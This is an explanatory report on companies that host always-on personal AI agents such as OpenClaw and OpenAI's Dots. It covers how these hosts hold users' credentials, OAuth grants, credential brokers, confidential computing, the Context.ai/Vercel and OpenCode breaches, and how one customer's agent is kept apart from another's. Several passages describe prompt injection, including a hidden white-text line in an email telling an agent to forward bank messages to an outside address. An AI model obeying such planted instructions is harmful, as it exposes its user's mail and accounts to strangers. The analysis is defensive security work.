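# Companies that host always-on personal AI agents: security risks and use as points of oversight

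## Always-on personal agents and the companies that host them

An always-on personal agent is AI software that acts continuously for one person through that person's email, calendar, files, chat accounts and sometimes money. It can respond to typed messages as a chatbot does, but it also works on schedules and triggers, such as a timer set for seven in the morning or an email that arrives at noon. The best-known one that anybody can install is OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. Meta, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX released rivals during 2026.

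Such an agent needs a computer that stays on, and many people would rather pay a company, called a host, to look after that computer than do it themselves. One host can therefore hold the logins and running agents of thousands or millions of people. An intruder who breaks into the host may gain access to all of them. But a regulator who wants to stop a dangerous agent, or an engineer who wants to spot one, also has a single place to go. How much weight the security risk and the oversight benefit each deserve depends on how agents work and what hosts do for their customers.

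### One agent through a morning

A hypothetical freelance translator uses OpenClaw. At seven, a timer goes off inside the runtime, the program that connects the AI model to everything else. OpenClaw calls its central process the Gateway. The runtime is a daemon, a background program that keeps running when no one is using it. According to AI Tools Atlas, a software directory, its "heartbeats and cron" let the agent act unprompted. A heartbeat is a recurring check for anything that needs doing. Cron, named after the Unix scheduler, starts a particular job at a particular time.

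The runtime now assembles a long text containing the translator's standing instructions, notes from earlier days, a list of the available tools, and the order to check her inbox. It sends this text to the model, which does the reasoning and usually runs in somebody else's data centre. Rentrop (2026) explains in *Hostinger Managed OpenClaw im Test*, a German review that carries affiliate links, that the runtime reaches the model through an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another, and that usage normally costs extra.

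The model responds with text, in this case a request to list the new mail. The model cannot open a mailbox, so the runtime does it, using a token the translator granted when she connected her account, and adds the messages to its next request to the model. The loop then repeats. A client wants to move Tuesday's call, so the model requests the calendar, the runtime fetches it, and the model proposes Thursday and drafts a reply. The translator has forbidden the agent to write to clients without her approval, so the runtime sends her the draft on WhatsApp. She approves it, and the email goes out. The runtime then saves a note in a file that this client prefers afternoons.

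That file is part of the agent's memory. The model retains nothing between requests, so anything the agent appears to remember on Friday is text that the runtime stored on Tuesday and supplied to the model again. WhatsApp is the message channel here, but Telegram, Slack or Discord would also work. The mailbox and the calendar are connected accounts, and each needs a credential (a password, key, token or session cookie) that lets the agent act in it. Many users also install skills, which are folders of written instructions for specific tasks, such as issuing invoices, often with code to carry them out.

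All of this reaches the model as text, including the user's requests and strangers' emails, which makes agents vulnerable to their most familiar weakness, prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, the client's email might also contain a line in white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward the last ten messages from the bank to an outside address, and the model might obey. The attacker doesn't need a password, only a way to put text in front of an agent that already has one. Attackers can also hide instructions in web pages, shared documents and downloaded skills.

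### Why people pay for a machine that never sleeps

If the translator ran her agent on a laptop and closed the lid, the seven o'clock timer would not fire and the client's email would wait. Another reason to run the agent elsewhere, according to Rentrop, is that a badly configured agent with this much freedom can do real damage on the computer where its user keeps everything else.

Neither reason requires a powerful machine. The heavy computation happens at the model provider, and Rentrop notes that OpenClaw will run on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card. A host operator's account on the site Backlist suggests that each agent uses little memory. The operator put 500 OpenClaw instances on a cluster of 18 servers, about 28 per server, and capped each instance at 4 GB of memory. If all 500 had reached the cap at once, they would have needed 2,000 GB. The servers had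 16 GB each, or 288 GB in total, so the setup works only if most agents are idle most of the time.

So customers are paying mainly for upkeep. MyClaw, one of the early hosts, advertised its service in a launch notice, Product Hunt's *MyClaw*, by listing what goes wrong at home: broken ports, conflicting Python versions, and errors in Docker (software that runs programs in isolated containers). The notice adds that most people give up before they ever use OpenClaw. That is a seller's estimate, though one of OpenClaw's maintainers has warned that people who cannot use a command line should avoid it for safety reasons. In *Secured & Managed OpenClaw Hosting Built for EVERYONE!*, Cloudways promises a running agent in under two minutes.

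### What makes a company a host

A host is a company other than the user that runs the agent's software and stores its data. Running the software means installing the runtime, choosing which version is live, restarting it after a crash and being able to switch it off. Storing the data means that the agent's memory, conversations and credentials are on machines the company controls. In doubtful cases, a company is not a host if the customer has to install security patches for the runtime.

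By that test, a model provider is not a host. A Cloudways customer brings a key from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and that provider bills for the model separately. If the provider cancelled the key, the agent would stop replying, but Cloudways would still hold its timers, its memory and the token for the mailbox. A service that supplies only tools or logins is not a host either. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Dots agents can, with permission, fill in website logins saved in the password manager 1Password. 1Password stores those logins but does not run the agent.

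A company that rents out bare servers comes closer to being a host, since it owns the disks and can shut the server down. Hostinger, a web-hosting company, sells OpenClaw both on a managed plan and on a virtual private server (VPS), a rented slice of a larger machine. On the managed plan, Hostinger installs the program, keeps it on the latest stable version and patches it. On the VPS, the customer gets root access, meaning full administrative control, and is responsible for setup, updates and security. One click installs OpenClaw on either plan, but VPS customers still have to maintain it themselves, so they are self-hosting. So is somebody who rents a server with AWS's *OpenClaw AI Agent*, a ready-made disk image in Amazon's marketplace, and then administers it alone. "Host" therefore describes a role, which Hostinger fills for only some of its OpenClaw customers.

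Cloudways is a slightly less clear example of a host, since every plan includes a terminal in which customers can type commands to their agent's software. It still counts as a host because it tests each OpenClaw release before putting it on customers' instances, holds back faulty releases, and makes the backups.

OpenAI clearly hosts Dots. According to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026), each Dot works from its own cloud computer, and OpenAI supplies that computer, the runtime, the model and a monitoring system that can pause or stop an agent. A Dot can also work directly on its owner's laptop if the owner agrees, but OpenAI still runs it.

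OpenAI is a developer host, a company that makes a model and also hosts its own personal agent. Cloudways, Hostinger and MyClaw are independent hosts, which run agent software but did not make the model behind it. Gcore, a cloud company, is also an independent host, because the model it bundles with its hosted OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The distinction usually matters in practice because a developer host has the user's accounts, the agent's memory and the model's reasoning. An independent host can also have all three if it runs an openly licensed model on its own servers, as Gcore may do with DeepSeek's. Where the model comes from an outside provider, as at Cloudways, they are shared between at least two companies, and sometimes three. For example, Rentrop found that Hostinger's standard setup reaches its models through an intermediary called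 Nexos.ai.

### OpenClaw and the trade that grew up around it

The independent hosts exist because of one program and its licence. Steinberger released it as Warelay, and Willison (2026) dates the first recorded change to its code to 25 November 2025. By January it was called Clawdbot, after Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Anthropic complained about its trademark, so Steinberger renamed the program Moltbot on 27 January 2026. He changed the name to OpenClaw three days later because he had never liked the sound of Moltbot. Willison noted that by mid-February 600 people had contributed to the code and 196,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it. Steinberger announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August, with easier installation, a new interface and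 shared cloud sessions.

OpenClaw's MIT License lets anyone sell a service built on the program. But OpenClaw "was designed for exactly one user", according to the United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization*, and the project's own rule is one trust boundary per Gateway. A host with a thousand customers who do not know one another therefore has to run about a thousand separate copies.

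Companies were selling those copies within weeks. The software vendor PageLines, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, reports in its *OpenClaw Hosting Comparison* that a service called SimpleClaw signed up 397 subscribers in five days. Its creator promptly listed it for sale at $2.25 million and cut the price to $225,000 within a day. KiloClaw, a hosted version of OpenClaw from the company Kilo, launched on 18 February and has since closed. Kilo provided the computing for free for longer than the promised week, then in March set a price of $25 a month, or $9 for customers who committed to six months (Kilo, 2026).

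The service that independent hosts sell has changed little since. TestingCatalog's *MyClaw launches managed, always-on OpenClaw agent*, a MyClaw-sponsored article, describes a private instance that runs around the clock in its own container, with MyClaw handling updates, security and daily backups. Some sellers promise much less than "always-on" suggests. Under the beta terms for its hosted OpenClaw, Gcore allows one instance per account, may suspend or terminate it on 24 hours' notice even while it is in use, and does not guarantee service.

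Advertised prices can also understate the full cost. Hostinger's low monthly rate applies to customers who pay for the whole term upfront. In May 2026, Rentrop found the managed plan discounted to €6.53 a month from a regular price of €22.60. It was cheaper than Hostinger's VPS plans because it came without dedicated computing resources or root access. Hostinger advertises AI credits as included, but Rentrop had to count them as an extra, starting at €5.99 a pack. Hostinger's *OpenClaw costs* puts the full monthly cost of running OpenClaw, including model use and maintenance, anywhere between about $6 and more than $200.

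### The developer hosts

Independent hosts typically charge customers for the server and separately for how much they use the model. Developer hosts mostly charge a flat subscription that covers both, or charge nothing.

Meta launched its Muse agent in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta's press release, *Introducing Muse*, describes a dedicated secure computer with its own browser for the agent to work on. Most uses are free, Riley reports, and Meta sells subscriptions to heavier users. OpenAI released its own agents, called dots, on 29 September to subscribers on ChatGPT's more expensive plans. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that dots were off by default for Enterprise customers. On 2 December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that it was extending them to the $20 Plus plan worldwide and that they were now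 on by default for Enterprise customers. A company's staff can now have agents without an administrator choosing to turn them on.

Google had launched Gemini Spark earlier. Begeek's *Gemini Spark sort de l'ombre, mais pas pour tout le monde* (2026) reported in July that Spark was reaching Google's Pro subscribers in the United States as well as those on the more expensive Ultra plan. It was still unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria, according to *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026). SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, launched Grok Bot in August. The only available figures for its plans come from Le Fil IA's *Elon Musk l'admet, le modèle économique de l'IA Grok est mort* (2026), a machine-written summary, published without human review, of a ZDNET France article. Anthropic released a research preview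 called Claude Duet on 21 October, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026).

| Service | Kind of host | Advertised price per month | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostinger, managed OpenClaw | independent | from $5.99 | June 2026, Hostinger |
| Cloudways, managed OpenClaw | independent | $9.99 to $79.99, charged by the hour | October 2026, Cloudways |
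| MyClaw | independent | $19 to $79 | undated |
| Dots | developer | within ChatGPT Plus ($20) or Pro (from $100) | December 2026, Keverenge |
| Muse | developer | free for most uses | September 2026, Riley |
| Gemini Spark | developer | within Google AI Pro ($20, US) or Ultra ($100 to $200) | July 2026, Begeek |
| Grok Bot | developer | $30, $100 or $200 | November 2026, Le Fil IA |

A developer host that charges a flat fee has to absorb the cost of heavy users. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote at the start of November that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he was answering a customer whose allowance had run out four days early. Meta also called Muse costly to run, and expects to make its computing ten times more efficient within a year. *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably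 high'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of consumer products admitted Dots were "on the compute heavy side". OpenAI has since begun sending easier tasks to smaller models. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as the original on harder everyday tasks, by OpenAI's own measure. That saving turned a $100 feature into a $20 one in two months. If costs keep falling like this, the developer hosts can afford to take on many more people, and an independent host that charges $20 for the server alone will have a hard time justifying its price.

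### How many customers, and at how few hosts

The large user numbers all come from developer hosts. According to Osmonbekov, SpaceX told analysts in October that Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users, twice the September figure, and Meta said that Muse had attracted 10 million users in the weeks since its launch. OpenAI announced in December that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*), but probably far fewer of them have ever used a Dot.

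The few figures for independent hosts that come from payment records are very small. TrustMRR, a site that reads small companies' revenue directly from their payment processors, showed 19 active subscriptions at one host in late November (TrustMRR's *Clawhosters.com*) and nine at another, worth $52 a month (TrustMRR's *LobsterLand*). A third host, apparently unrelated to MyClaw despite its name, had taken $20,651 in total and had no active subscriptions by September (TrustMRR's *MyClaw.host*). No comparable figures exist for Hostinger or Cloudways, which could have far more OpenClaw customers.

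In the April 2026 press release *Open-Claw.org Surpasses 100,000 Users with Managed Cloud Hosting for OpenClaw* (2026), the host Open-Claw.org claims an unverified user base several thousand times that of Clawhosters, but does not say how many of those users pay or still have an agent running. Even the more modest figures for SimpleClaw are not quite consistent. PageLines reports monthly revenue of $17,000 from 397 subscribers, or about $43 each, but puts the hosting at around $20.

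These figures cannot be added together because one counts paid weekly users, another counts people who have tried Muse since September, and another counts active subscriptions. Nobody has a count of the people who run OpenClaw on their own machines, and GitHub stars do not provide one, since people can star a project without installing it. There are no reliable market shares, and nobody has measured how concentrated the hosting market is.

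That gap matters for judging whether hosts are chokepoints, places through which so much activity passes that whoever controls them can watch, stop or damage it. Meta is already a chokepoint for people who use Muse, whatever its share of the wider market, because their agents run on Meta's computers. Clawhosters is one for its 19 subscribers. It is harder to say whether a handful of companies together form a chokepoint for always-on agents in general. The market is probably concentrated, because Meta's figure of 10 million and SpaceX's of 800,000 would have to be wildly inflated for the small independents to matter beside them. This is still a guess, and of the missing numbers, the count of people who host their own agents could most easily overturn it.

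## What it means for a host to hold a user's credentials

The translator's agent can read her mail at seven in the morning, even if she is asleep and her laptop is off, because she once clicked "Allow" on a Google page and her host's servers have stored the token Google issued ever since. A thief who copied the token could read her mail too. A host has custody of a credential, such as this token or a password, if it can use the credential, even if none of its staff can read it.

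### The credentials an agent uses

A user who connects an agent to a model, a mailbox, a chat channel, a few websites and a bank card gives the host several kinds of credential. Each service sets its own credential lifetimes, so those below are typical.

| Credential | What it opens | Usual lifetime | How the owner ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | paid use of a model, billed to the owner | until revoked | delete it in the model provider's dashboard |
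| OAuth access token | the parts of an account that the user agreed to share | often about an hour | usually by waiting for it to expire |
| OAuth refresh token | a supply of new access tokens for the same parts | months, or until revoked | remove the app in the account's settings |
| Bot token | everything the agent's bot can do on Telegram, Discord or Slack | until replaced | issue a new one at the message service |
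| Browser session cookie | nearly everything a signed-in user can do on a website | hours to months | sign out of all sessions |
| Payment details | purchases up to the card's limit | until the card expires | ask the bank for a new card |

Most of these are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy. *AI Identity* (2026) contrasts them with proof-of-possession tokens, which are tied to a secret key that stays with the legitimate agent. Each use requires a new signature made with that key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. Such tokens are still unusual in agent software. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of giving tools to agents, in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

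A token that lets an agent read a user's mail can also give control of accounts the user never connected, because banks, shops and social networks send password-reset links and login codes by email. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) counts one-time passwords from email among the credentials that agents handle. Session cookies also give broad access. A thief who has one can often skip the password and any second factor, because the website checked them before issuing the cookie. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, list the hijacking of logged-in browser sessions among the attacks on OpenClaw.

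Theft of a credential can do permanent harm even when the credential is easy to cancel. The owner of a stolen model API key can delete it in a minute and is left with a bill for the thief's usage. A user can remove an app's access to a mailbox about as quickly, but a thief who has used that access keeps any mail they have already downloaded.

### How an OAuth grant works

OAuth is a standard that lets a user admit one company's software to an account at another company without handing over the password. When the translator connects her Gmail account to a hosted agent, the exchange usually runs like this:

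1. The host has already registered its app with Google, which gave it a public client ID and a client secret that only the host should know.
2. The translator clicks "Connect Gmail". The host redirects her browser to Google with the client ID, a list of the permissions the app wants, and a request for access while she is away.
3. She signs in on Google's own page, so the host never receives her password. Google displays the permissions and she agrees.
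4. Google sends her browser back to the host with a code that works once and expires within minutes.
5. The host's server sends Google this code together with the client secret. Google returns an access token and a refresh token.
6. The host attaches the access token to every request for her mail. When it expires, the host sends Google the refresh token and the client secret, and receives a new access token.

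The last step can repeat for months without the translator's involvement. Signing out of Google ends her own session, which depends on a cookie in her browser, but does not affect the grant. The grant is a separate entry in Google's records that links her account, the host's app and a list of permissions. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), such tokens work without the user's password and keep working after the password changes, although a provider can choose to cancel them at that point.

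Agarwal explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* (2026) that the app stores both the access token and the refresh token on its own server. The host normally keeps the client secret on its servers too, which weakens a safeguard, because a thief usually needs that secret to use a stolen refresh token.

### Why encryption does not take the host out of the picture

Hosts often reassure customers that they encrypt stored credentials. There is a short argument that this cannot be enough:

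1. An always-on agent acts while its user is absent.
2. Acting in the user's accounts requires a usable credential.
3. So something at the host must be able to use that credential with nobody present.
4. So encrypting the credential in storage does not remove the host from the parties whom the user has to trust.

Companies that sell these agents advertise unattended work, and the software is built for it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gateway that keeps standing connections to message channels and model providers. A user could switch off the schedules and triggers, but would then have something close to a chatbot.

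An agent can do some tasks without a user's credentials, such as reading public web pages. The translator could also set up a rule that forwards her clients' emails to an address belonging to the agent. The host would then have those emails but no access to her mailbox. The agent would still need a credential to search her old mail or to do anything in her name, such as replying from her address.

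The inference to step 3 is easier to challenge, because the credential could be stored elsewhere, such as on her phone or with another company. It would still have to be available at seven in the morning when software at the host requested it. The host could then use the credential without being able to copy it. That is still custody, but a weaker form, and the difference matters a good deal after a break-in, because a thief who couldn't copy the credential can't keep using it after losing access to the host.

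Encrypting a stored token protects it against some threats, such as a stolen disk. But the runtime needs the token in readable form whenever the agent uses it, so software that runs unattended must have access to the decryption key. An intruder who controls that software can decrypt the token the same way the host does.

Engineers have proposed several ways around this argument. One way to compare them is to consider an intruder who breaks into a host at noon and is removed at three. If the host stores refresh tokens with the decryption key nearby, the intruder leaves with copies of the tokens and the client secret, and can keep reading customers' mail until somebody cancels each grant.

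### A broker between the agent and the account

A broker is a separate program that adds the credential to a request only as it leaves for the outside service. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for healthcare companies, the agent sends its request, without the key, to a neighbouring container, which adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. The container also limits how often the agent can make requests, where they can go and how large they can be. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) presents a prototype built on the same principle, so the agent can use a secret but not reveal it.

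In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a working broker that their employer, Corvic AI, sells. On 27 September they ran code where an agent's code would run and looked for the credential in environment variables (settings that a program can read as it runs), in twelve likely file locations and in the outgoing request. They did not find it, although a request to GitHub still succeeded. They also contacted three "echo" services, which send back whatever they receive, and none returned a credential. All 16 checks came out as they had predicted. One connection failed because the broker put a key in the wrong part of the request, but it did not leak the key.

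This is a small but sensible test that a vendor ran on its own product. The successful GitHub request rules out a complete lack of network access as the explanation. The bigger limitation for judging hosts is that every check started from the agent's side. Kenney and colleagues did not verify how Corvic manages its encryption keys, stores tokens, separates customers or restricts its administrators, and those are what an intruder inside the company would target.

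The test still addresses a real weakness. The security company Aikido (2026) found that openhands-sdk, a toolkit for building agents, copied model keys into an environment shared by the whole running program. On a server with several customers, one customer's conversation could expose another's key. A broker would have kept the keys out of that environment.

The damage therefore depends on where the intruder got in. If they control only the agents, they can send requests through the broker until three and keep whatever those requests return, but they get no tokens. If they control the broker, they get everything, as before. They also don't need to steal a token if they can get an agent to misuse it. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score several threats out of 25, before and after adding the broker. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score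 for prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and the score for an over-broad permission only from 20 to 15.

### Short-lived and narrow grants

Another approach is to make each token less useful if stolen. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that issues a new token for each delegated task. The broker limits the token's permissions to that task and ties it to the identity of the one agent that will use it, so it doesn't work for anybody else. The token expires soon afterwards.

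A stolen token that lasts an hour and works from any machine is much less dangerous than a stolen refresh token, but an hour is enough time for a program to download a mailbox. Expired tokens also have to be replaced. If a system at the host obtains the new ones, an intruder who controls that system can keep obtaining them until the host removes the intruder. An intruder who has copied the long-lived secret used to obtain tokens can continue even after being removed, as they could with a stolen refresh token. Tying each token to one agent's key prevents its use elsewhere, but an intruder who controls that agent can still use the token there.

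Narrow permissions limit the damage even while an intruder still has access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems should check each action when the agent attempts it, rather than issue a broad credential at the start and trust the agent from then on. A host could let the translator's agent read her calendar but not change it, so that an intruder could not delete her appointments. Email is harder to restrict. Google's permissions separate reading mail from sending it, but an agent allowed to read a client's letters can also read a bank's login codes.

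### Approval on the user's phone

The translator's agent already sends her a draft on WhatsApp for approval before it emails a client. This kind of approval protects her from the agent's mistakes. But the runtime enforces the rule and can already use the token, so an intruder who controls the runtime can send the email without asking her.

In Ganesan's design, the outside service itself checks for the user's approval. The user first signs a mandate that states which services the agent may use, what it may do there and until when, and which actions need fresh approval. She signs with a passkey, a login key that normally stays in her phone's secure hardware. When the agent attempts an action that needs fresh approval, the phone displays a summary and she uses the passkey to sign a digital fingerprint of that action. The service refuses to act without the signature, and nobody can reuse it for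 a different action. The phone has to calculate the fingerprint from the same details it displays. Otherwise, a compromised host could show her one payment and get her signature for another.

An intruder at such a host could not make a payment on their own. But they could do anything the mandate allows without fresh approval, which for a useful agent probably includes reading mail. They could also send plausible approval requests to thousands of phones and wait for some tired customers to tap "yes". Ganesan acknowledges this approval fatigue and says only user studies will show how carefully people read the prompts. Requiring approval for everything would defeat the purpose of an always-on agent, since the seven o'clock check would have to wait until the translator woke up.

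Ganesan had not built a full version by November 2026, and it could not protect anyone's accounts with Google, banks or shops until those companies accepted the new signatures. For now, Ganesan's work shows only that the problem may have a solution.

### Confidential computing

Of these ideas, only confidential computing directly addresses the claim about encryption. A program normally needs its data unencrypted in memory while it runs, and an administrator of the machine can read that memory. Processors with this feature encrypt the program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. They can also produce an attestation, a signed report of exactly which software is running. A key service compares the reported software with the version it expects and releases the credentials only if they match.

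Ganesan's cloud version uses this to protect agents' keys from an attacker who has altered the software but not the hardware. The altered program produces a different report, so it never receives the keys. In the noon-to-three example, an intruder with administrator access could shut down the agents but not copy tokens from their memory.

This is difficult because part of a host's job is to install updates, and every update changes the report, so somebody has to tell the key service to accept the new version. If the host decides, an intruder who gets into its release system can publish a version that sends the tokens out, and the key service will accept it. If the customer decides, she is again doing maintenance that she pays the host to do. Having an outside auditor approve each release seems the most promising option, though it would delay urgent security patches.

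Confidential computing also requires trust in the chip makers and cloud companies that vouch for the reports, and Ganesan's threat model leaves out physical attacks on the chips. It doesn't help with prompt injection either, since a protected agent still reads strangers' emails. If the model runs at another company, the text of the user's mail leaves the protected memory with every request.

The argument therefore holds for hosts that rely on encrypted storage but needs qualifying for the rest. A host that makes and approves its own updates can always give itself access to the user's credentials. If its release process were separately audited and the credentials were locked to protected hardware, the user would have to trust the host much less than she does now.

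### From Context.ai into Vercel

Two break-ins in 2026 show what happens when a company loses credentials it keeps for other people. Neither company hosted personal agents, but one came close.

Context.ai, which sells AI software to businesses, released a consumer product called AI Office Suite in June 2025. According to *Security Update* (2026), the company's statement, users could let its agents act in their other applications through a service run by another company, which the statement does not name. In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud systems. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one affected customer, and shut down the systems and the product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had also "likely compromised OAuth tokens" belonging to some consumer users.

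Vercel runs websites and web applications for software developers. It was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up for AI Office Suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker took over this employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems. The attacker then read environment variables that customers had stored, which often contain passwords and API keys. Vercel calls the affected customers a "limited subset" and has not published their number. It declared the incident closed on 16 October.

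The two companies agree on that route, although Context.ai says only that the attacker "appears" to have used a stolen token. Nobody has confirmed how the attacker got into Context.ai. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* traces the break-in to an employee whose computer was infected in February 2026 with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords, after a search for cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock calls this "highly probable" because it was the only such infection at Context.ai in its database. That is decent circumstantial evidence from a company that sells access to such data. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin, but the statement of 19 April does not mention malware.

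The Hacker News (2026) also reports an explanation from the security company OX Security, which starts with the Vercel employee installing Context.ai's browser extension and signing in with a work account. Both explanations could be true, since Hudson Rock's covers how the attacker reached Context.ai and OX Security's covers how Vercel became exposed. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, later said that the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai and pointed to malware that searches for valuable tokens, according to TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise' exposed*. His statement is consistent with Hudson Rock's theory but doesn't prove it.

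The stored tokens are the part of the incident most relevant to personal agents. Arcade, which sells a competing way to connect agents to accounts, blames apps that keep long-lived, broad tokens on their servers, which makes them attractive targets. Arcade has an interest in saying so, but the description fits AI Office Suite, and it would fit any host that stores refresh tokens for agents that work overnight. Shutting down the servers did not by itself cancel the stolen grants, because the grants were recorded at Google. A company that had never done business with Context.ai suffered much of the damage.

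The jump from one person's account to many customers' secrets is less relevant to personal agents. It depended on what a Vercel employee could reach, and a freelance translator's mailbox gives no comparable access. The risk would be greater for people who connect an agent to a work account, as Vercel's employee did. That may become common now that OpenAI has turned Dots on by default for its Enterprise customers.

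### The keys in OpenCode Console

OpenCode is a coding agent that developers run on their own computers. Its optional hosted service, Console, lets a team save its model provider keys in one place. Console then acts as a kind of broker, using the keys on behalf of team members, who never see them.

On the night of 16 October 2026, an intruder got into an old OpenCode system. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the company's email to affected users, in which it said that it was already decommissioning the system and that saved keys "may have been exposed". The affected users, 1.4% of Console users by OpenCode's count, had all linked an outside provider. OpenCode has not said how many people were affected. The number can't be calculated from the 13 million or so monthly users its chief executive claimed in July, because that figure covers all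 of OpenCode, not just Console.

OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone copied or used a key, but some users say somebody did. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) cites one developer who reported $281 of unauthorised use on an OpenAI key and $168 on an Anthropic key, and another who reported losing $1,700. These are the users' own accounts, but several people noticed strange bills at about the same time, so coincidence is unlikely.

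Console's design kept keys away from colleagues, but it could not protect them from an intruder who reached Console's key storage. Deleting a key from Console did not cancel it at the provider. A spending limit set in Console could not stop a thief from bypassing Console and sending requests directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. The breach did not expose keys that developers had kept on their own machines.

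Console could not revoke the leaked model keys, but the model providers could. Lydia Hallie, an Anthropic employee, said the company had revoked all the Claude keys it suspected had leaked, according to 新智元's Chinese technology news report *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026). An independent host that stores its customers' model keys, as Cloudways does, is in much the same position as Console. But its customers have also connected mailboxes, chat accounts and perhaps payment cards. After a similar breach, each of those services would have to cancel its own credentials, and a thief could already have read customers' mail by then.

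### What companies promise about credentials

The Vercel breach is also the best test of the claim that stored credentials are encrypted. SANS, a security training organisation, quotes Rauch's statement that Vercel keeps all customer environment variables "fully encrypted at rest". Trend Micro repeats this in its text but says in a table that ordinary variables were not encrypted. Vercel's bulletin supports Rauch, since it says the attacker was able to "enumerate and decrypt" these variables. The attacker got past the encryption by using systems that could decrypt them.

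Vercel did let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which stopped anyone from reading it back after it was saved, and it found no evidence that the attacker obtained any variables marked this way. But customers had to choose this setting for each variable. Vercel has since said that it is making the setting the default. A company that hosts personal agents could likewise let its programs use a stored token without giving staff or customers a screen that displays it. An intruder would then have to take over the programs that use the tokens, which is harder than reading them on a settings page.

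Context.ai said in a statement that it had "identified and stopped" the March incident. It did stop the intruder's access to its servers, but it acknowledged in the same statement that it learned of the stolen tokens in April. The later discovery matters more to users whose tokens were stolen, because they could not have known to cancel their grants until then.

The independent hosts mostly advertise the machine the agent runs on. MyClaw's private container can keep one customer's agent away from another's, but it does not determine which of MyClaw's staff and systems can use the tokens inside. The daily backups may add to the risk. If they include the agent's tokens, a customer who deletes her agent leaves copies of them behind until MyClaw deletes the backups too. Vercel similarly warned its customers that deleting a project or an account does not make a stolen secret safe.

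Under OpenAI's arrangement with 1Password, the saved passwords stay with 1Password. But when a Dot logs in to a website from its cloud computer, the website normally gives the browser on that computer a session cookie, which puts the session in OpenAI's custody. Locking 1Password only prevents the next login, so the user has to sign out at the website to end the current session.

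## How hosts separate one customer's agent from another's

A host with a thousand customers stores all their mailbox tokens next to a thousand agents that strangers can send messages to. If one of those agents goes wrong, or its owner is dishonest, the host has to keep it away from the other 999 customers' tokens. Most websites solved a version of this problem long ago, but their solution does not work for OpenClaw.

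### Why strangers cannot share one Gateway

An online invoicing service typically runs one program for all its customers and keeps their records in one database, with each record labeled with its owner's account number. When a customer asks for an invoice, the program checks this label and refuses if the invoice belongs to someone else. Programmers sometimes forget this check and cause a leak, but the method is sound because customers can only make the program do the few things its programmers wrote.

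People use an agent because it can do things its programmers did not write code for. OpenClaw's assistant can run any shell command (an instruction given directly to the operating system) and read and write files, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that the Gateway also holds the credentials and the connections to message channels. If two customers shared a Gateway, a rule about who may read which conversation would give little protection, because either customer's agent could run a command to open the file where the Gateway saved the other's conversations.

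OpenClaw does not try to enforce such a rule. It supports one trust boundary per Gateway, which means one person or a team whose members trust each other. Each conversation has a session key, but the Gateway uses it only to route messages, and OpenClaw warns against treating it as proof of permission. A sandbox limits which files and connections a program can reach. By default, OpenClaw leaves sandboxing off and runs commands without asking for approval. Also by default, any unsandboxed agent that has tools can list, read and search every session on its Gateway, including other users' transcripts. Sandboxing one agent limits what it can read, but unsandboxed agents on the same Gateway can still read its transcripts.

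Suppose the translator shared a Gateway with a dentist she had never met. If the dentist asked his agent to find every message about overdue invoices, the agent might well return hers too, even though nobody had broken in. An attacker could get the same result by emailing the dentist's agent a hidden instruction.

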